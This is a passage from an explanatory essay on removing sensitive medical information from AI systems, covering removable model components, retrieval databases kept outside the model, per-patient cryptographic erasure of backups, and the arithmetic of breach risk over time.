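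The models had between 160 million and 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than those that run coding agents, and nobody can add the design to an existing model. Wang and Liu also state that exact deletion from context doesn't establish anything about the weights or certify compliance with any law. If the model has already written a reply that mentions antiretroviral drugs, that reply has its own block and stays there until someone deletes it too.

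### Keeping facts outside the model

A hospital may not need to train a model on its patients' records. It can keep the records in a searchable database and have a program add the relevant ones to the model's context when a doctor asks a question. The model's training must cover medicine and how to read a record, but not which patients have HIV. The database can also check whether the person asking is allowed to see a record, which a model's weights cannot do.

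An administrator can routinely delete a patient's record from the database. Its embedding must also be deleted from the search index, which often contains one for each record. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the record's meaning and can reveal some of its content. The records stay out of a model's weights only as long as nobody trains it on the conversations in which doctors used them. Summaries written from a record also remain after it is deleted, as they do in an agent's memory.

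Backups are the other weak point. The hospital can use cryptographic erasure, which means encrypting each patient's records with a separate key and destroying that key to make the records unreadable. At 32 bytes each, keys for two million patients take up 64 megabytes, so the hospital can easily store them separately and delete backups of the key file after, say, 30 days. After that, a destroyed key cannot be recovered. As with Linera, the model has to read decrypted text, so destroying the key does not affect a provider's log of the conversation.

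### Would anyone build these systems?

This is the best argument against telling designers to treat every exposure as permanent. A designer who believes nothing can be removed has little reason to train separate experts or give each patient a separate key, and will probably put everything into one model and one log. Removal then becomes impossible because nobody prepared for it. This would hurt patients most, because the usual alternative to deletion is to let the exposed information expire, which works for credentials but not for diagnoses.

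The advice also leaves out copies that have left the owner's control but have not been stolen yet. Suppose a provider has a 1% chance each year of a break-in in which somebody copies all its data. A record kept for 30 years has a 26% chance of being stolen, while one deleted after two years has a 2% chance. OPM now plans to collect detailed health-insurance claims on federal workers and their families and store them for 30 years, as Wagner (2026) reports in *Lawmakers again raise alarm over OPM’s health records collection plan*. Senate Democrats objected that this could expose the workers to another breach. Effective deletion would reduce that risk, although it cannot undo the theft of the fingerprints.

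These designs protect only information that somebody put in the removable part. The hospital's programmer pasted the diagnosis into a debugging session because it was in a log, and nobody had marked the log as medical data. If a developer later trained on that session, the diagnosis would end up among millions of other conversations, not in a hospital expert that the hospital could withdraw. Suppose a diagnosis appears in 20 places and staff put each copy in the right system 95% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 copies are removable is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%.

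None of these designs can delete a copy that someone has already taken. If an intruder has downloaded the provider's logs, destroying the patient's key doesn't remove the readable text from the intruder's copy. Withdrawing a hospital's expert from a model likewise doesn't remove it from weights that people have already saved. OPM discovered millions of fingerprints in its own archives only after the theft. Being able to delete them would have protected their owners only if someone had known about them and deleted them before they were stolen.
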